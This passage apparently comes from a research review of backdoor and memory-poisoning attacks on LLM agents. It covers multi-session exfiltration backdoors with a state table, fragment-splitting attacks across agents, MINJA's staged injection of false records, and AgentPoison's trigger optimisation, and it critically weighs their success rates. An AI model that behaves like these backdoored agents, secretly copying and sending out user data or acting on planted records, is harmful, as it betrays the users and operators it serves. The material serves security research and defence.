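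However, the backdoored version beat the clean version only for the two models with earlier WebShop training. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, clean training alone was as good or better in every test. In the test with random pages, almost all of the backdoored AgentLM-7B's 8-point advantage came from tasks where no random page appeared. It completed 64.6 percent of those tasks, compared with 54.2 percent for the clean version. When a random page did appear, it completed 1.8 percent, and the clean version completed none. The backdoored models also had additional training examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of rollback from the effect of more data.

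Even so, anyone choosing a version of AgentLM-7B by its score on the ordinary shopping test would pick the backdoored one over the other two.

### Triggers in plans, memory and tool output

Chain-of-Trigger changes the model, but an attacker can also put a trigger into a plan, a retrieved text or a tool's output. Feng and colleagues compared attacks at these three stages in agents for question answering, coding, web use and simulated driving. They counted an attack as successful if the agent did what the attacker specified, such as deleting a database or stopping the car suddenly. The table gives the average ASR by model family, in percent.

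| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.58 | 77.97 | 60.28 |
| Claude | 10.43 | 54.82 | 23.07 |
| Gemini | 39.49 | 75.39 | 48.98 |
| Qwen | 35.41 | 55.45 | 54.45 |
| DeepSeek | 27.84 | 38.91 | 42.20 |

The abstract describes the GPT figures as trigger persistence, but the results table gives them as average ASRs, so they measure how often the agent carried out the attacker's chosen behaviour. Feng and colleagues do not show for how many steps the trigger stayed in the agent's context.

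Each GPT average covers two small models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, on questions, code and driving. The planning figure comes from a single attack, BadChain, which adds a malicious step to the model's reasoning. The memory figure averages three attacks and the tool figure two. All three averages exclude the website tasks, on which Feng and colleagues tested only one GPT model, GPT-4o mini. Its ASR there was below 9 percent for every attack, and including those results would lower the three averages to about 37, 68 and 52 percent.

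Attacks on the same stage also differ widely in ASR, so the stage's average is a poor guide to any one of them. The average for the tool stage was 60 percent. Across the six combinations of GPT model and task, AdvAgent, which manipulates what a web agent reads, had an ASR between 79 and 96 percent, while DemonAgent, which hides encrypted fragments in tool output, ranged from 4 to 83 percent.

None of the three memory attacks had to get a false record past a memory writer, so the high memory figure is not the success rate of memory poisoning in an ordinary assistant. PoisonedRAG and TrojanRAG target document collections, and AgentPoison assumes an attacker who can edit the store. The result suggests that poisoned text is effective once the agent retrieves it, at least in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. For Qwen, memory and tool attacks were about equally successful, and for DeepSeek the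 tool attacks did slightly better. Feng and colleagues measured task accuracy with and without the attack, but not the false trigger rate.

### Fragments divided among several agents

In some systems, a manager agent splits the user's request into parts and gives them to sub-agents, each with its own tools and memory. *Collaborative Shadows* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can split a backdoor in the same way, without changing any model.

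The attacker poisons some of the tools and cuts a malicious program into fragments. A poisoned tool works normally, but the first time an agent calls it, it also adds one encrypted fragment to its output, which the agent stores in memory. The fragment looks like meaningless text and contains no instruction the agent could follow. When the agents have finished, the attacker searches all their memories, decrypts the fragments, checks that the set is complete and in order, and runs the program.

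One fragment carries the harmful function and any sensitive data that an agent has passed to the tool. The others supply the code around it. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of these supporting fragments, and $\chi(p)$ is 1 when fragment $p$ has appeared exactly once and 0 otherwise, the program can run only if

$$\prod_{p \in \mathcal{C}} \chi(p) = 1$$

If any fragment is missing, the product is zero. The attack's trigger keys are calls to particular tools, spread across agents that may never receive each other's results.

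Zhu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the program ran and wrote the stolen data to a file. They used 100 database tasks, 100 tasks for teams of agents with different roles, and a harder set of tasks on tracing malicious database operations. Attack success rates (ASRs) are in percent.

| Model | Database tasks | Team tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99 | 95 | 77.1 |
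| GLM-4.5-Air | 99 | 98 | 71.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98 | 99 | 55.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 99 | 100 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 97 | 55.7 |

Even without an attack, the agents completed only 48 to 72 percent of the harder tasks. The attack depends on the agent calling the right tools along the way, so it fails when the agent doesn't. Zhu and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice, since nobody would deploy a system that cannot do its job. But the result also shows how much the attack's near-perfect success rates depend on easy tasks.

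They depend even more on the request. Zhu and colleagues added a subtask to each request that directs the agent with the sensitive data to the poisoned tool. When they left the original requests unchanged, the ASR was close to zero. This helps the attack stay hidden, because ordinary users rarely set it off by accident. But the attacker has to write the request as well as supply the tools, and must be able to read every agent's memory and run a program afterwards. An attacker with that much access to a real system could probably steal the data in simpler ways.

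The researchers also calculated the chance of accidental activation if agents chose their tools at random. This chance falls with more private tools or more required fragments, and rises when more of the tools are public, since any agent can call public tools. Real agents choose tools to suit the task, so the calculation shows roughly how the design affects the risk but doesn't estimate the risk itself.

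The attack succeeded much less often when Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it for *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Their version had four fragments, and they ran it on five open models of 3 to 35 billion parameters. At least one fragment entered 981 runs, and the complete program ran in 428 of them, an ASR of 43.6 percent. The rate was 14.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 72.1 percent for Gemma 4 26B. For Qwen3-4B, it was 84 percent when the agents used weather, news and geography tools, but 19 percent when they searched a database.

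This is not an exact replication. The sub-agents worked at the same time instead of one after another, and both the models and the tasks were different. But the lower rate is easy to understand for an attack that needs all of its parts. If the four fragments were independent and each arrived with probability $p$, the attack would succeed with probability $p^4$. A rate of 43.6 percent then requires only

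$$p = 0.436^{1/4} \approx 0.81$$

so an agent could call each poisoned tool four times out of five and the attack would still fail more often than not. Adding keys makes accidents rarer, but when the agent has to collect them itself, it also gives the attack more chances to fail.

The divided program was still easy to detect. Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained a detector to monitor runs in progress. It flagged 99.5 percent of successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps remaining, and raised a false alarm in about 1 percent of runs without fragments. Each fragment is a conspicuous block of encrypted text, even though no single observation contains the whole program. The detector relied largely on the length and randomness of that text, and it raised the alarm later in the run when the researchers removed these cues.

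A single agent can also collect the fragments. Fernandez Arias and colleagues describe SkillTrojan, an attack that hides parts of an encrypted program in several harmless-looking skills of one coding agent and puts them together when a trigger appears.

### Progress stored between sessions

In all these attacks, the keys arrive during a single run. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, instead spread an attack over several sessions by having the agent record its progress in persistent memory. Their main example is an agent that never has file access and network access in the same session. It cannot read a secret file and send it out in one session, but it can copy the contents into memory and send them in a later one.

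Dai and colleagues assume a supply-chain attacker whose only action once the model is in use is to get an initial trigger into the agent's context a single time. The trigger is a random string of five characters. They put it in the user's first request, but it could also come from a tool's output.

They describe the attack as a Mealy machine, a table that takes a state and an observation and gives an action and the next state. If $s$ is the current state and $\sigma$ the observation, then

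$$(s, \sigma) \mapsto \big(\delta(s, \sigma),\, \lambda(s, \sigma)\big)$$

where $\delta$ gives the next state and $\lambda$ the action. The table for the file example is short:

| State | Observation | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not started | No trigger | None | Not started |
| Not started | Trigger present | Store the trigger and the new state in memory | Collect |
| Collect | No file tools | Wait | Collect |
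| Collect | File tools available | Read the target file and save its contents to memory | Exfiltrate |
| Exfiltrate | No network tools | Wait | Exfiltrate |
| Exfiltrate | Network tools available | Send the saved contents to the attacker | Finished |

Suppose the office assistant runs on such a model. On Monday a request contains the trigger, and the assistant stores a note that it is in the "collect" state. On Tuesday it has no file tools, so it leaves the note unchanged. On Wednesday it can open files, so it copies the target information into memory and changes the state to "exfiltrate". On Thursday it has no network access and waits again. On Friday it can reach the network and sends the data out. It also works on the user's task in every session. Each conversation begins without any text from the earlier ones, so only the memory connects them.

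Once the attack has started, each row of the table is a small composite backdoor with two trigger keys, the stored state and the available tools. Dai and colleagues trained the model on 800 attack examples, each showing one step, and 200 ordinary tasks. Separating the steps let them choose how many examples to give each one, whereas in complete attacks some steps, such as those inside a loop, would appear more often than others.

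### Where the attack loses runs

The tests followed the same five-session pattern, with 100 triggered and 100 untriggered episodes in each of three runs. Outcome ASR is the share of triggered episodes in which the agent sent the correct data to the attacker's address. Program ASR also requires every step to be correct, with no forbidden action such as rewriting the stored state during a waiting session. The two false trigger rates come from episodes without the initial trigger. One counts any attack action, such as storing the attack's state in memory, and the other counts only attempts to send data. All figures are averages in percent.

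| Model | Outcome ASR | Program ASR | False trigger, any action | False trigger, sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 82.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0 | 71.7 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.0 | 88.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 96.7 | 94.7 | 7.3 | 0.3 |

Outcome ASR is more useful for estimating harm, since a victim doesn't care whether the agent followed the attacker's plan exactly. Program ASR measures how reliably the model learned the table. Dai and colleagues break it down by session, and the next table gives the percentage of all triggered episodes that were still correct after each session.

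| Model | 1: start | 2: wait | 3: collect | 4: wait | 5: send |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0 | 92.3 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.0 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.7 | 96.7 | 94.7 |

Nearly all the failed runs with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B failed in session 3, when the agent had to find the file, copy the right contents and update its state. Some Qwen2.5-7B runs failed there too, but more failed in session 5, where its success rate fell by over 13 points. Few runs failed in the waiting sessions. These sessions are also easier, because an agent without file or network tools can't collect or send too early, and mostly has to avoid changing its notes.

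Dai and colleagues also tested each step on its own, starting from a correctly filled memory. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded at collecting in 96 percent of sessions and at every other step in 100 percent, which would suggest a Program ASR of about 96 percent, compared with the measured 82.7. For Qwen2.5-7B, the separate rates multiply to about 88 percent, compared with the measured 71.7. The tests used different text-generation settings, which may explain part of the gap. It is also likely that the agent does worse in a full run because it has to work from its own notes, including any mistakes in them. Tests of single steps, like those of Chain-of-Trigger, can therefore overestimate how often the whole attack succeeds.

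Program ASR varied little across the three runs for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, but it was 66, 79 and 70 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 97, 89 and 98 percent for Ministral-3-14B. The runs used different random seeds and target data, but each model was trained only once, so they don't show how much ASR would change if the attacker retrained the model.

### Branches, loops and accumulated conditions

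The same method works for more complicated tables, though not equally well. In one version, where the agent could collect the information from either files or emails before sending it, program ASR was 74 to 99 percent. Without the trigger, Qwen2.5-7B took some attack-related action in 12 percent of episodes and tried to send data in 3 percent, while the other models had no false triggers.

Another version contained a loop in which the agent saved a record, checked in a later session whether it was still current, and collected a new one if it was not. Over seven sessions, Program ASR was 90 and 91 percent for the two 14-billion-parameter models, 66 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 26 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Only 47 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's episodes were still correct after the first session, so the loop itself was not its main problem.

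Another version most resembles an ordinary composite trigger. The agent watched for news of negative earnings, negative cash flow and halted supplies, which arrived in separate sessions and in any order. It recorded the three events as binary digits, starting from 000, and sent a report when the digits reached 111. Program ASR was 97 to 100 percent, with false trigger rates of at most 2 percent. This test was easier because it lasted only three sessions and the agent had all the necessary tools throughout.

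Dai and colleagues also ran the file example in the real OpenClaw software, one of the agents that Dash and colleagues attacked, but with a controlled set of tools. Program ASR was 85 percent for both Qwen models, and Outcome ASR was 89 percent for the smaller and 90 percent for the larger. Without the trigger, the smaller model performed some attack-related action in 10 percent of episodes and tried to send data in 4 percent. The corresponding figures for the larger model were 3 and 2 percent.

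### What the attack depends on

To test whether the model had learned separate steps, Dai and colleagues replaced the training examples for one step at a time with ordinary tasks. The missing step then failed in every test, for all four models. The other steps mostly still worked, although starting the attack became up to 17 points less reliable. Disabling any one necessary step would therefore stop the theft, but an agent that can no longer send the data may still copy it into memory.

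The backdoor changed scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than one point. Its effect on agent tasks varied. Three of the models improved on WebShop, but Llama-3.1-8B's average score fell from 55.33 to 42.39, a drop that a buyer with access to the original model might notice.

The attack also depends on how the agent's memory works. Both test systems add the stored notes to the context at the start of every session. OpenClaw does this with a file called MEMORY.md, so the agent doesn't have to search for its notes, as it would with the retrieval that Dash and colleagues describe. In a system that fetches only records similar to the current request, a note about the state of an attack might never reach the model. Dai and colleagues have not tested the attack on such a system, or in everyday use, where conditions are less orderly.

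In the separate tests of each step, the researchers wrote the "collect" or "exfiltrate" state into memory themselves, and the model continued from there in at least 95 percent of sessions. Anyone who knew the format and could plant such a record in a backdoored agent's memory could therefore probably start the attack in the middle, without the initial trigger appearing in a request.

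## Getting a false record into memory

An attacker who can neither train the model nor edit the memory store must get the agent to create the false record. How hard this is depends on which part of the software selects what to keep.

### How agents decide what to store

Some agents write to memory through a tool or a separate manager program. Others log each finished task so they can later look up how they handled similar ones. Text from outside can mislead any of these agents into storing a false record.

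Dash and colleagues point out that a model that calls a memory tool has no reliable way to separate instructions from data. If Northgate's email includes a request to remember something, the model can mistake it for a request from the purchasing manager. A separate memory manager has a similar problem, because the transcript it summarises mixes the user's words with tool output.

Agents that log tasks automatically do so with little or no checking of the content. The attacker only has to make the agent err once, and the agent then stores the mistake as an example to follow. Some agents log a task only if the user was satisfied with it, but this doesn't stop an attacker who is the user.

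If the model has to call a tool to write to memory, researchers can observe the write directly. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) scores separately whether the agent called the memory tool and whether it sent data to the attacker in any session. With one defence in place, Qwen-3-32B sent the data in the first session, although the attack was designed to work through memory in a later one. A study that counted only thefts would have wrongly attributed this one to memory poisoning.

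### How MINJA makes an agent record its own mistake

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, the best-known query-only attack. It targets agents that log each request with their own reasoning and later retrieve the entries most similar to a new request as worked examples.

The attacker wants the agent to confuse two things, for example to look up patient B whenever someone asks about patient A. The ideal false record pairs an ordinary question about A with reasoning that switches to B. The attacker can't write this record to memory directly, and the agent wouldn't produce such reasoning from an ordinary question, so the attacker gets the agent to create the record in stages.

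First, the attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a few sentences with an invented reason for using B instead. The agent repeats this reason in its reasoning, answers about B and logs the exchange. Next, the attacker sends the question again with the last of the added sentences removed. The agent now retrieves its earlier log entry as an example and copies the reasoning, even though the new request contains less of the invented reason. The attacker keeps removing sentences until only the ordinary question remains. By then the agent switches to B because it is copying its earlier log entries.

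The last record in the series is the most useful to the attacker. Its question looks like one the victim might ask, so the agent is likely to retrieve it, and the false link between A and B appears only in the agent's reasoning. An employee with an account on a shared office assistant could use the same method to link Northgate to another supplier's entry.

Dong and colleagues tested three agents. EHRAgent answers questions about patient records by writing database code, and they ran it on two hospital datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU. RAP shops in WebShop, the simulated shop also used to test Chain-of-Trigger. The third agent, which they built, answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU. For each combination of agent, model and dataset, they chose nine pairs of terms to confuse and wrote 15 attack questions per pair (10 on MMLU). They sent each question in several progressively shorter versions,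 mixed with ordinary requests from other users. All figures are average percentages.

| Agent and model | Dataset | Write rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | MIMIC-III | 95.6 | 57.0 |
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | eICU | 98.5 | 90.0 |
| RAP, GPT-4 | WebShop | 96.3 | 77.4 |
| RAP, GPT-4o | WebShop | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| Question answering, GPT-4 | MMLU | 100.0 | 68.9 |
| Question answering, GPT-4o | MMLU | 100.0 | 68.9 |

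Overall, the write success rate averaged 98.2 percent and the ASR averaged 76.8 percent. Dong and colleagues counted a write as successful if the agent produced the attacker's reasoning in reply to an attack question. They did not count records in the memory store, but EHRAgent and the question-answering agent log every task, so for those agents the number of successful writes should match the number of stored records. RAP logs only the tasks that satisfied the user.

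The ASR is the share of later questions about the victim term for which the agent's response contained the attacker's reasoning. It measures retrieval and use together after all 10 or 15 of the attacker's attempts, so it does not show how often a single attempt succeeds. With GPT-4 on MMLU, the ASR ranged from 40 to 100 percent across pairs, although each pair had only ten test questions.

The memory setup in these tests favoured the attacker. EHRAgent began with four records and the other two agents with none. None of the ordinary requests (50 per pair for EHRAgent and RAP, 30 on MMLU) mentioned the victim term, so no other user had left a correct record about patient A. On MIMIC-III, the attacker shortened each of 15 questions four times, making 75 versions in total. EHRAgent logs everything, so its memory could hold up to 75 false records beside 54 genuine ones.

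Dong and colleagues also varied the number of ordinary requests. On MIMIC-III, as the number rose from 25 to 100, the ASR fell from 68.9 to 31.1 percent and the write rate from 100 to 82.2 percent. On eICU and WebShop, the ASR hardly changed and was still 88.9 and 97.8 percent, respectively, with 100 requests. They suggest that MIMIC-III differs because its questions are short and similar from patient to patient, so questions about other patients can be retrieved instead of the false records.

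### The same attack against correct records

In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues retested MINJA on a health-records agent in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They cite an ASR of over 70 percent on most datasets for the original attack, which slightly overstates the results because only three of the six averages above exceed that figure.

The researchers varied the records already in memory, the number of attack requests, and the number of records the agent retrieves for each question. In the more realistic version, memory already held six genuine records, of which four were general health questions and two were correctly answered questions about the victim patient. They repeated the tests with 50 different wordings of the false claim. The table gives the ASR, the percentage of trials in which the agent used the wrong patient's data.

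| Genuine records | Attack requests | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 62 | 53 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 13 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38 | 27 |

Six genuine records were enough to stop the attack almost completely, and doubling the number of attack requests did not help the attacker. Retrieving more records helped the attacker because it brought the false ones back into the context.

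The false records still got into memory. Sunil and colleagues report an "injection success rate" of 93 to 100 percent for Llama, which seems to measure how often the agent accepted the false claim. For GPT-4o-mini, they use the same label for something closer to a retrieval rate, which fell from 100 to 27 percent when they added genuine records. The genuine records lowered this rate by taking places among the three records that the agent later retrieved from memory.

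The genuine records also seem to have helped the agent resist the attack after retrieval. With six genuine records and four attack records in memory, an agent that retrieves ten should see all four attack records. Yet GPT-4o-mini gave the wrong patient's data in only 38 percent of these trials, compared with 62 percent when it had no correct examples to follow.

This attack was much weaker than the original. It used two to four requests, while Dong and colleagues sent 15 questions in several versions each. It also involved only one pair of patients, one test question and two small models. The agent compared questions by edit distance, the number of characters that must be changed to turn one text into another. This measure favours a genuine question about the same patient over one with extra sentences attached. For these reasons, the size of the drop may not carry over to other systems.

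Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be even harder to attack. That probably depends on which records it holds, since the eICU and WebShop results suggest that unrelated records give little protection. A newly admitted patient also has no correct records to compete with the false ones.

### Four write channels in two assistants

Dash and colleagues studied the content attacker, who doesn't need the shared memory that MINJA depends on. In their June 2026 study, they distinguish four write channels by what starts the write and what determines the content:

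- **Explicit instruction.** The agent reads a request to remember something and stores what it asks for.
- **Standing policy.** The operator's instructions tell the agent to keep useful information, and the model judges what qualifies.
- **Compaction.** The agent summarises a long conversation when its context fills up or the session ends, and saves the summary.
- **Experience to procedure.** The agent turns a completed task into a reusable skill.

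An attacker can exploit the first channel with a plain command. The attacker can also make the command conditional on the user saying "yes" or "ok" to something, so that the write happens just after the user appears to agree. To exploit the standing policy, the attacker offers a false fact or an invented account of a successful past task. Compaction tends to preserve whatever comes up often, so the attacker repeats a claim in different words. The attacker can also make a document long enough to trigger compaction while the claim is still in context. For the last channel, the attacker inserts a harmful step into a task that the agent will save as a skill.

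Dash and colleagues built 3,240 test cases and ran them on OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B. A second language model checked whether the store contained the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it, and then whether the agent's behaviour in one later session reflected the stored instruction. Each cell shows, in percent, the write rate, the rate of later effects among successful writes, and the end-to-end rate, which is the product of the two.

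| Attack | Channel | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Instruction | 18.3 / 44.2 / 8.1 | 42.7 / 86.3 / 36.8 |
| Conditional command | Instruction | 67.9 / 13.8 / 9.4 | 76.0 / 92.8 / 70.5 |
| False fact | Policy | 8.3 / 5.9 / 0.5 | 64.5 / 42.1 / 27.2 |
| False past task | Policy | 31.7 / 11.7 / 3.7 | 73.3 / 35.5 / 26.0 |
| Repeated claim | Compaction | 45.1 / 11.3 / 5.1 | 85.2 / 69.9 / 59.5 |
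| Harmful step in a skill | Procedure | not applicable | 58.3 / 61.7 / 36.0 |

The average write rate was 34.3 percent on OpenClaw and 66.7 percent on Hermes. Because the model was the same, the difference must come from the software around it. Hermes has a looser policy on what to keep and compacts its memory at 2,200 characters. The gap was widest for the false fact, which contains no instruction. It was written to memory almost eight times as often on Hermes as on OpenClaw.

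On OpenClaw, no attack had an end-to-end success rate above 10 percent, even though the conditional command got into memory in two-thirds of cases. This is partly because OpenClaw, unlike Hermes, doesn't load its memory automatically.

Both agents also stored the conditional command far more often than the direct one. Dash and colleagues don't explain this, but the user's "yes" may make the memory write look authorised.

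Dash and colleagues tested email, Slack and web pages by giving the agent the attacker's text in a block labelled as untrusted external data, rather than through a tool. Agents in ordinary use may not get such a warning. The tests also don't show what happens to a poisoned skill over time. Hermes revises its skills after using them and treats every step that ran without an error as sound, so Dash and colleagues expect later versions to build on the harmful step.

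### Surviving a memory that rewrites

The hospital and question-answering agents in the MINJA tests saved their work to memory unchanged. Many newer memory systems select only certain facts and reword them before storing them. The *MemPoison* attack of May 2026 targets three of these systems, A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0. It plants a backdoor by storing a false statement with a trigger, so that the agent repeats the statement when a later query contains the trigger. The attacker either talks to an assistant with shared memory or hides the text in a document that the victim's assistant reads.

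Rewriting can break such a record in several ways. AgentPoison puts its trigger next to unrelated harmful text, so the extractor may drop the trigger as noise. The extractor may also store the two as separate facts, so that a query with the trigger finds only the trigger and not the harmful text. Or it may reword the trigger so that it no longer matches the query. MINJA's records instead rely on a chain of reasoning, which the extractor may cut short or split.

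The new attack avoids this by joining the trigger and the falsehood in a statement that makes sense only if both parts stay together. The trigger also looks like the name of a person, place or organisation. Language models freely reword ordinary phrases when they summarise text, but they usually copy names exactly because changing a name would change the meaning. The researchers used a name-recognition model to find strings that pass for names, then adjusted them to help with retrieval.

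They tested personal, medical and financial assistants, each with 2,000 genuine records, and usually planted one false record with a single message. The ASR is the share of queries containing the trigger where the agent's answer followed the false record. Each cell gives the range of write rates, then the range of ASRs, across the three assistants, in percent.

| Memory | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison attack |
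|---|---|---|---|
| Stores text unchanged | 100; 43–72 | 100; 6–45 | 100; 92–99 |
| A-Mem | 12–87; 6–31 | 44–72; 11–26 | 98–100; 89–90 |
| LangMem | 46–79; 0–2 | 27–98; 1–3 | 91–100; 77–83 |
| Mem0 | 1–57; 0–2 | 17–53; 3–14 | 94–98; 91–95 |

The highest ASR on a memory system that rewrites records was 95 percent, for the personal assistant with Mem0. On that system, the sentence joining the trigger to the falsehood made the most difference. When the researchers put the two side by side instead, the write rate fell to between 49 and 58 percent and the ASR fell to zero. Without the step that makes the trigger resemble a name, the write rate was still 82 to 92 percent, but the ASR was only 36 to 68 percent.

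The older attacks' main difficulty came after storage. MINJA's write rate was 98 percent on the financial assistant with LangMem, yet its ASR was 1 percent. When the researchers planted the falsehood without a trigger, the three rewriting systems stored it in 87 to 100 percent of attempts, but it never affected an answer because the agent never retrieved it as the top result for the test queries.

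The comparison probably understates what MINJA can do. Even with unchanged text, its ASR on the medical assistant was 6 percent, whereas Dong and colleagues measured 57 and 90 percent on hospital data with a different agent and many more attack requests. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which presents another memory attack, avoids comparing its ASR with those of MINJA and AgentPoison. It calls such a comparison unfair because the attacks assume different access and measure success differently.

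Successful MemPoison records also tended to survive ordinary use. After 40 rounds of harmless conversation, during which the memory merged, updated or discarded records, the ASR was still between 90 and 95 percent. But all of these rates apply only when the trigger appears in the later query, so the attacker has to get the victim to type it or hide it in something the agent will read while handling that query.

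The researchers then tried the attack on Hermes, where the same model answers the user and decides what to remember. They presented harmful medical advice as the user's own preference. The write rate was 100 percent for four of seven models, including GPT-4o, and 88 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 had a write rate of 83 percent and an ASR of 71 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a write rate of only 20 percent and an ASR of 12 percent. In an earlier test, where Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions and a separate system wrote the memories, the write rate was 92 percent and the ASR was 88 percent.

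The researchers conclude that safety training protects an agent better when the model selects what to store than when it reads what is already stored. The results fit this conclusion, but the two tests also used different agent software, which could explain some of the difference. The advice was also openly harmful, and a model that refuses to store dangerous medical advice might still store a false bank account number.

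### Ordinary emails as the way in

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (July 2026) describes GhostWriter, an attack that uses the hardest kind of text to recognise. It assumes a content attacker who sends the victim emails or calendar invitations. The attacker might write that a colleague has a new email address. The agent saves the claim and, when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, sends the message to the attacker.

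To make later retrieval more likely, the attacker guesses what the user will ask for and rewords the message until it resembles other emails on that topic. The attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the agent uses. In the researchers' tests, the attacker and the agent used different ones.

They tested 16 such scenarios on five memory designs (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS), each with four models. Every agent had first worked through a simulated week of emails and meetings. The reported results are mainly for messages that state false facts or make polite requests.

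On average, the agents stored the attacker's text in about 98 percent of attempts. Most designs stored it every time because they keep nearly everything they receive, either whole or in summary. Only Mem0 and ExpeL stored less, because the way they transform input sometimes lost the harmful part. In the study by Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw stored only 8 percent of similar false facts. A write rate near 100 percent may therefore reflect a lack of filtering more than a clever attack.

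The activation rate, or how often the false record changed the agent's behaviour, averaged about 60 percent. The researchers describe this rate as measured after retrieval, and if it covers only cases in which the agent retrieved the record, the end-to-end rate is lower. Retrieval averaged around 94 percent with GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but was as low as 57 percent for some combinations with the other two models.

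ExpeL was the most resistant design, with activation rates from 28 to 63 percent. It stores past tasks as examples, and the researchers think it treats a false record as one precedent among others rather than an established fact. MemoryOS with Llama 3.1 8B also had a low rate, 42 percent, but mainly because that combination often failed to carry out the user's request.

The researchers also sent the same agents a standard prompt-injection text. The agents stored it about as often as they stored the GhostWriter messages, but it changed their later actions in at most 16.7 percent of tests. It was not written to match any future request, so the agents seldom retrieved it.

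## Getting a false record retrieved

A false record has no effect until the agent's software puts it into the model's context. If the retrieval method selects only genuine records, the attack fails in that session, but the false record can still be retrieved in the next one.

*Membrane* (2026) illustrates how much a poisoning attack depends on retrieval. It presents a defence that stores examples of safe and unsafe requests, which a guard model consults before letting a request through. When the researchers injected false examples at rates of up to 20 percent, the success rate of harmful requests rose only from 2.1 to 2.5 percent. The guard retrieved the false examples 2.3 to 7.5 percent of the time, and a further check removed at least a third of those. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose more, from 10.8 to 15.4 percent.

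### What retrieval depends on

Suppose an agent fetches the $k$ records in its memory $M$ that are most similar to a request $q$. Ignoring ties, it retrieves a false record $f$ only if fewer than $k$ other records are more similar to the request:

$$\big|\{\, r \in M : \text{sim}(q, r) > \text{sim}(q, f) \,\}\big| < k$$

Whether the false record is retrieved therefore depends on its similarity to the request, on $k$, and on how many genuine records are more similar. The rule compares each record only with the request, so an agent can retrieve two records that contradict each other.

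Retrieving more records (a larger $k$) helped the attacker in the tests by Sunil and colleagues. But once the agent has retrieved every false record, increasing $k$ further adds only genuine ones, which the model can weigh against the false ones.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) distinguishes two ways to make a false record similar enough to a later request to be retrieved. The attacker can disguise the record as an ordinary request, as Dong and colleagues do in MINJA, so that the agent retrieves it when other users ask related questions. The attacker then has nothing more to do, but the agent may retrieve genuine records on the same subject instead. Alternatively, the attacker can use a trigger that gives the record and the later request something unusual in common. Few genuine records then match the request as closely, but the request has to contain the trigger.

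Some agents don't rank records by similarity. *Zombie Agents* (2026) covers agents that keep recent text in a rolling buffer, where a false record enters the context because it is recent. Others, such as Hermes, load their whole memory into every session, so the attacker doesn't need to get the false record retrieved.

### How AgentPoison chooses its trigger

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang et al., 2024) was the first paper to optimise a trigger for retrieval by an LLM agent. The attacker can add a few records to the agent's store and knows the embedding model. Each record pairs a past request, which serves as the search key, with an account of how the agent handled it. To create a false record, the attacker adds the trigger to an ordinary request and pairs it with an example of the action they want. When a user's request contains the same trigger, the agent should retrieve these examples and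 imitate them.

An arbitrary word would often fail, because it may barely change the embedding of a long request and the genuine records would still be nearer. The attacker therefore searches for a few tokens (words or parts of words) that move any request into a part of the embedding space where no genuine records lie. If $z$ is the trigger, the search solves this problem:

$$\min_{z} \; L_{\text{uni}}(z) + \lambda L_{\text{cpt}}(z) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad L_{\text{tar}}(z) \le \eta_{\text{tar}}, \quad L_{\text{coh}}(z) \le \eta_{\text{coh}}$$

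The weight $\lambda$ balances the first two losses, and the two $\eta$ values limit the other two. All four losses are averages over a sample $Q$ of ordinary requests. $E$ is the embedding model, and $q \oplus z$ is a request $q$ with the trigger $z$ added.

The **uniqueness** loss measures how far triggered requests lie from the genuine records. The attacker groups the genuine records into $N$ clusters with centres $c_1, \dots, c_N$ and computes

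$$L_{\text{uni}}(z) = -\frac{1}{N|Q|} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{q \in Q} \lVert E(q \oplus z) - c_n \rVert$$

The minus sign means that a lower loss corresponds to a greater average distance.

The **compactness** loss measures how far triggered requests lie from their own average, $\bar{E}(z)$:

$$L_{\text{cpt}}(z) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \lVert E(q \oplus z) - \bar{E}(z) \rVert$$

If this loss is small, requests on quite different subjects are close together once they contain the trigger, so a few false records placed nearby can be retrieved for all of them.

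The **target** loss concerns what the model does after retrieval. If $R(q \oplus z)$ is the set of retrieved records and $a$ the attacker's chosen action,

$$L_{\text{tar}}(z) = -\frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} p_{\text{LLM}}\big(a \mid q \oplus z,\, R(q \oplus z)\big)$$

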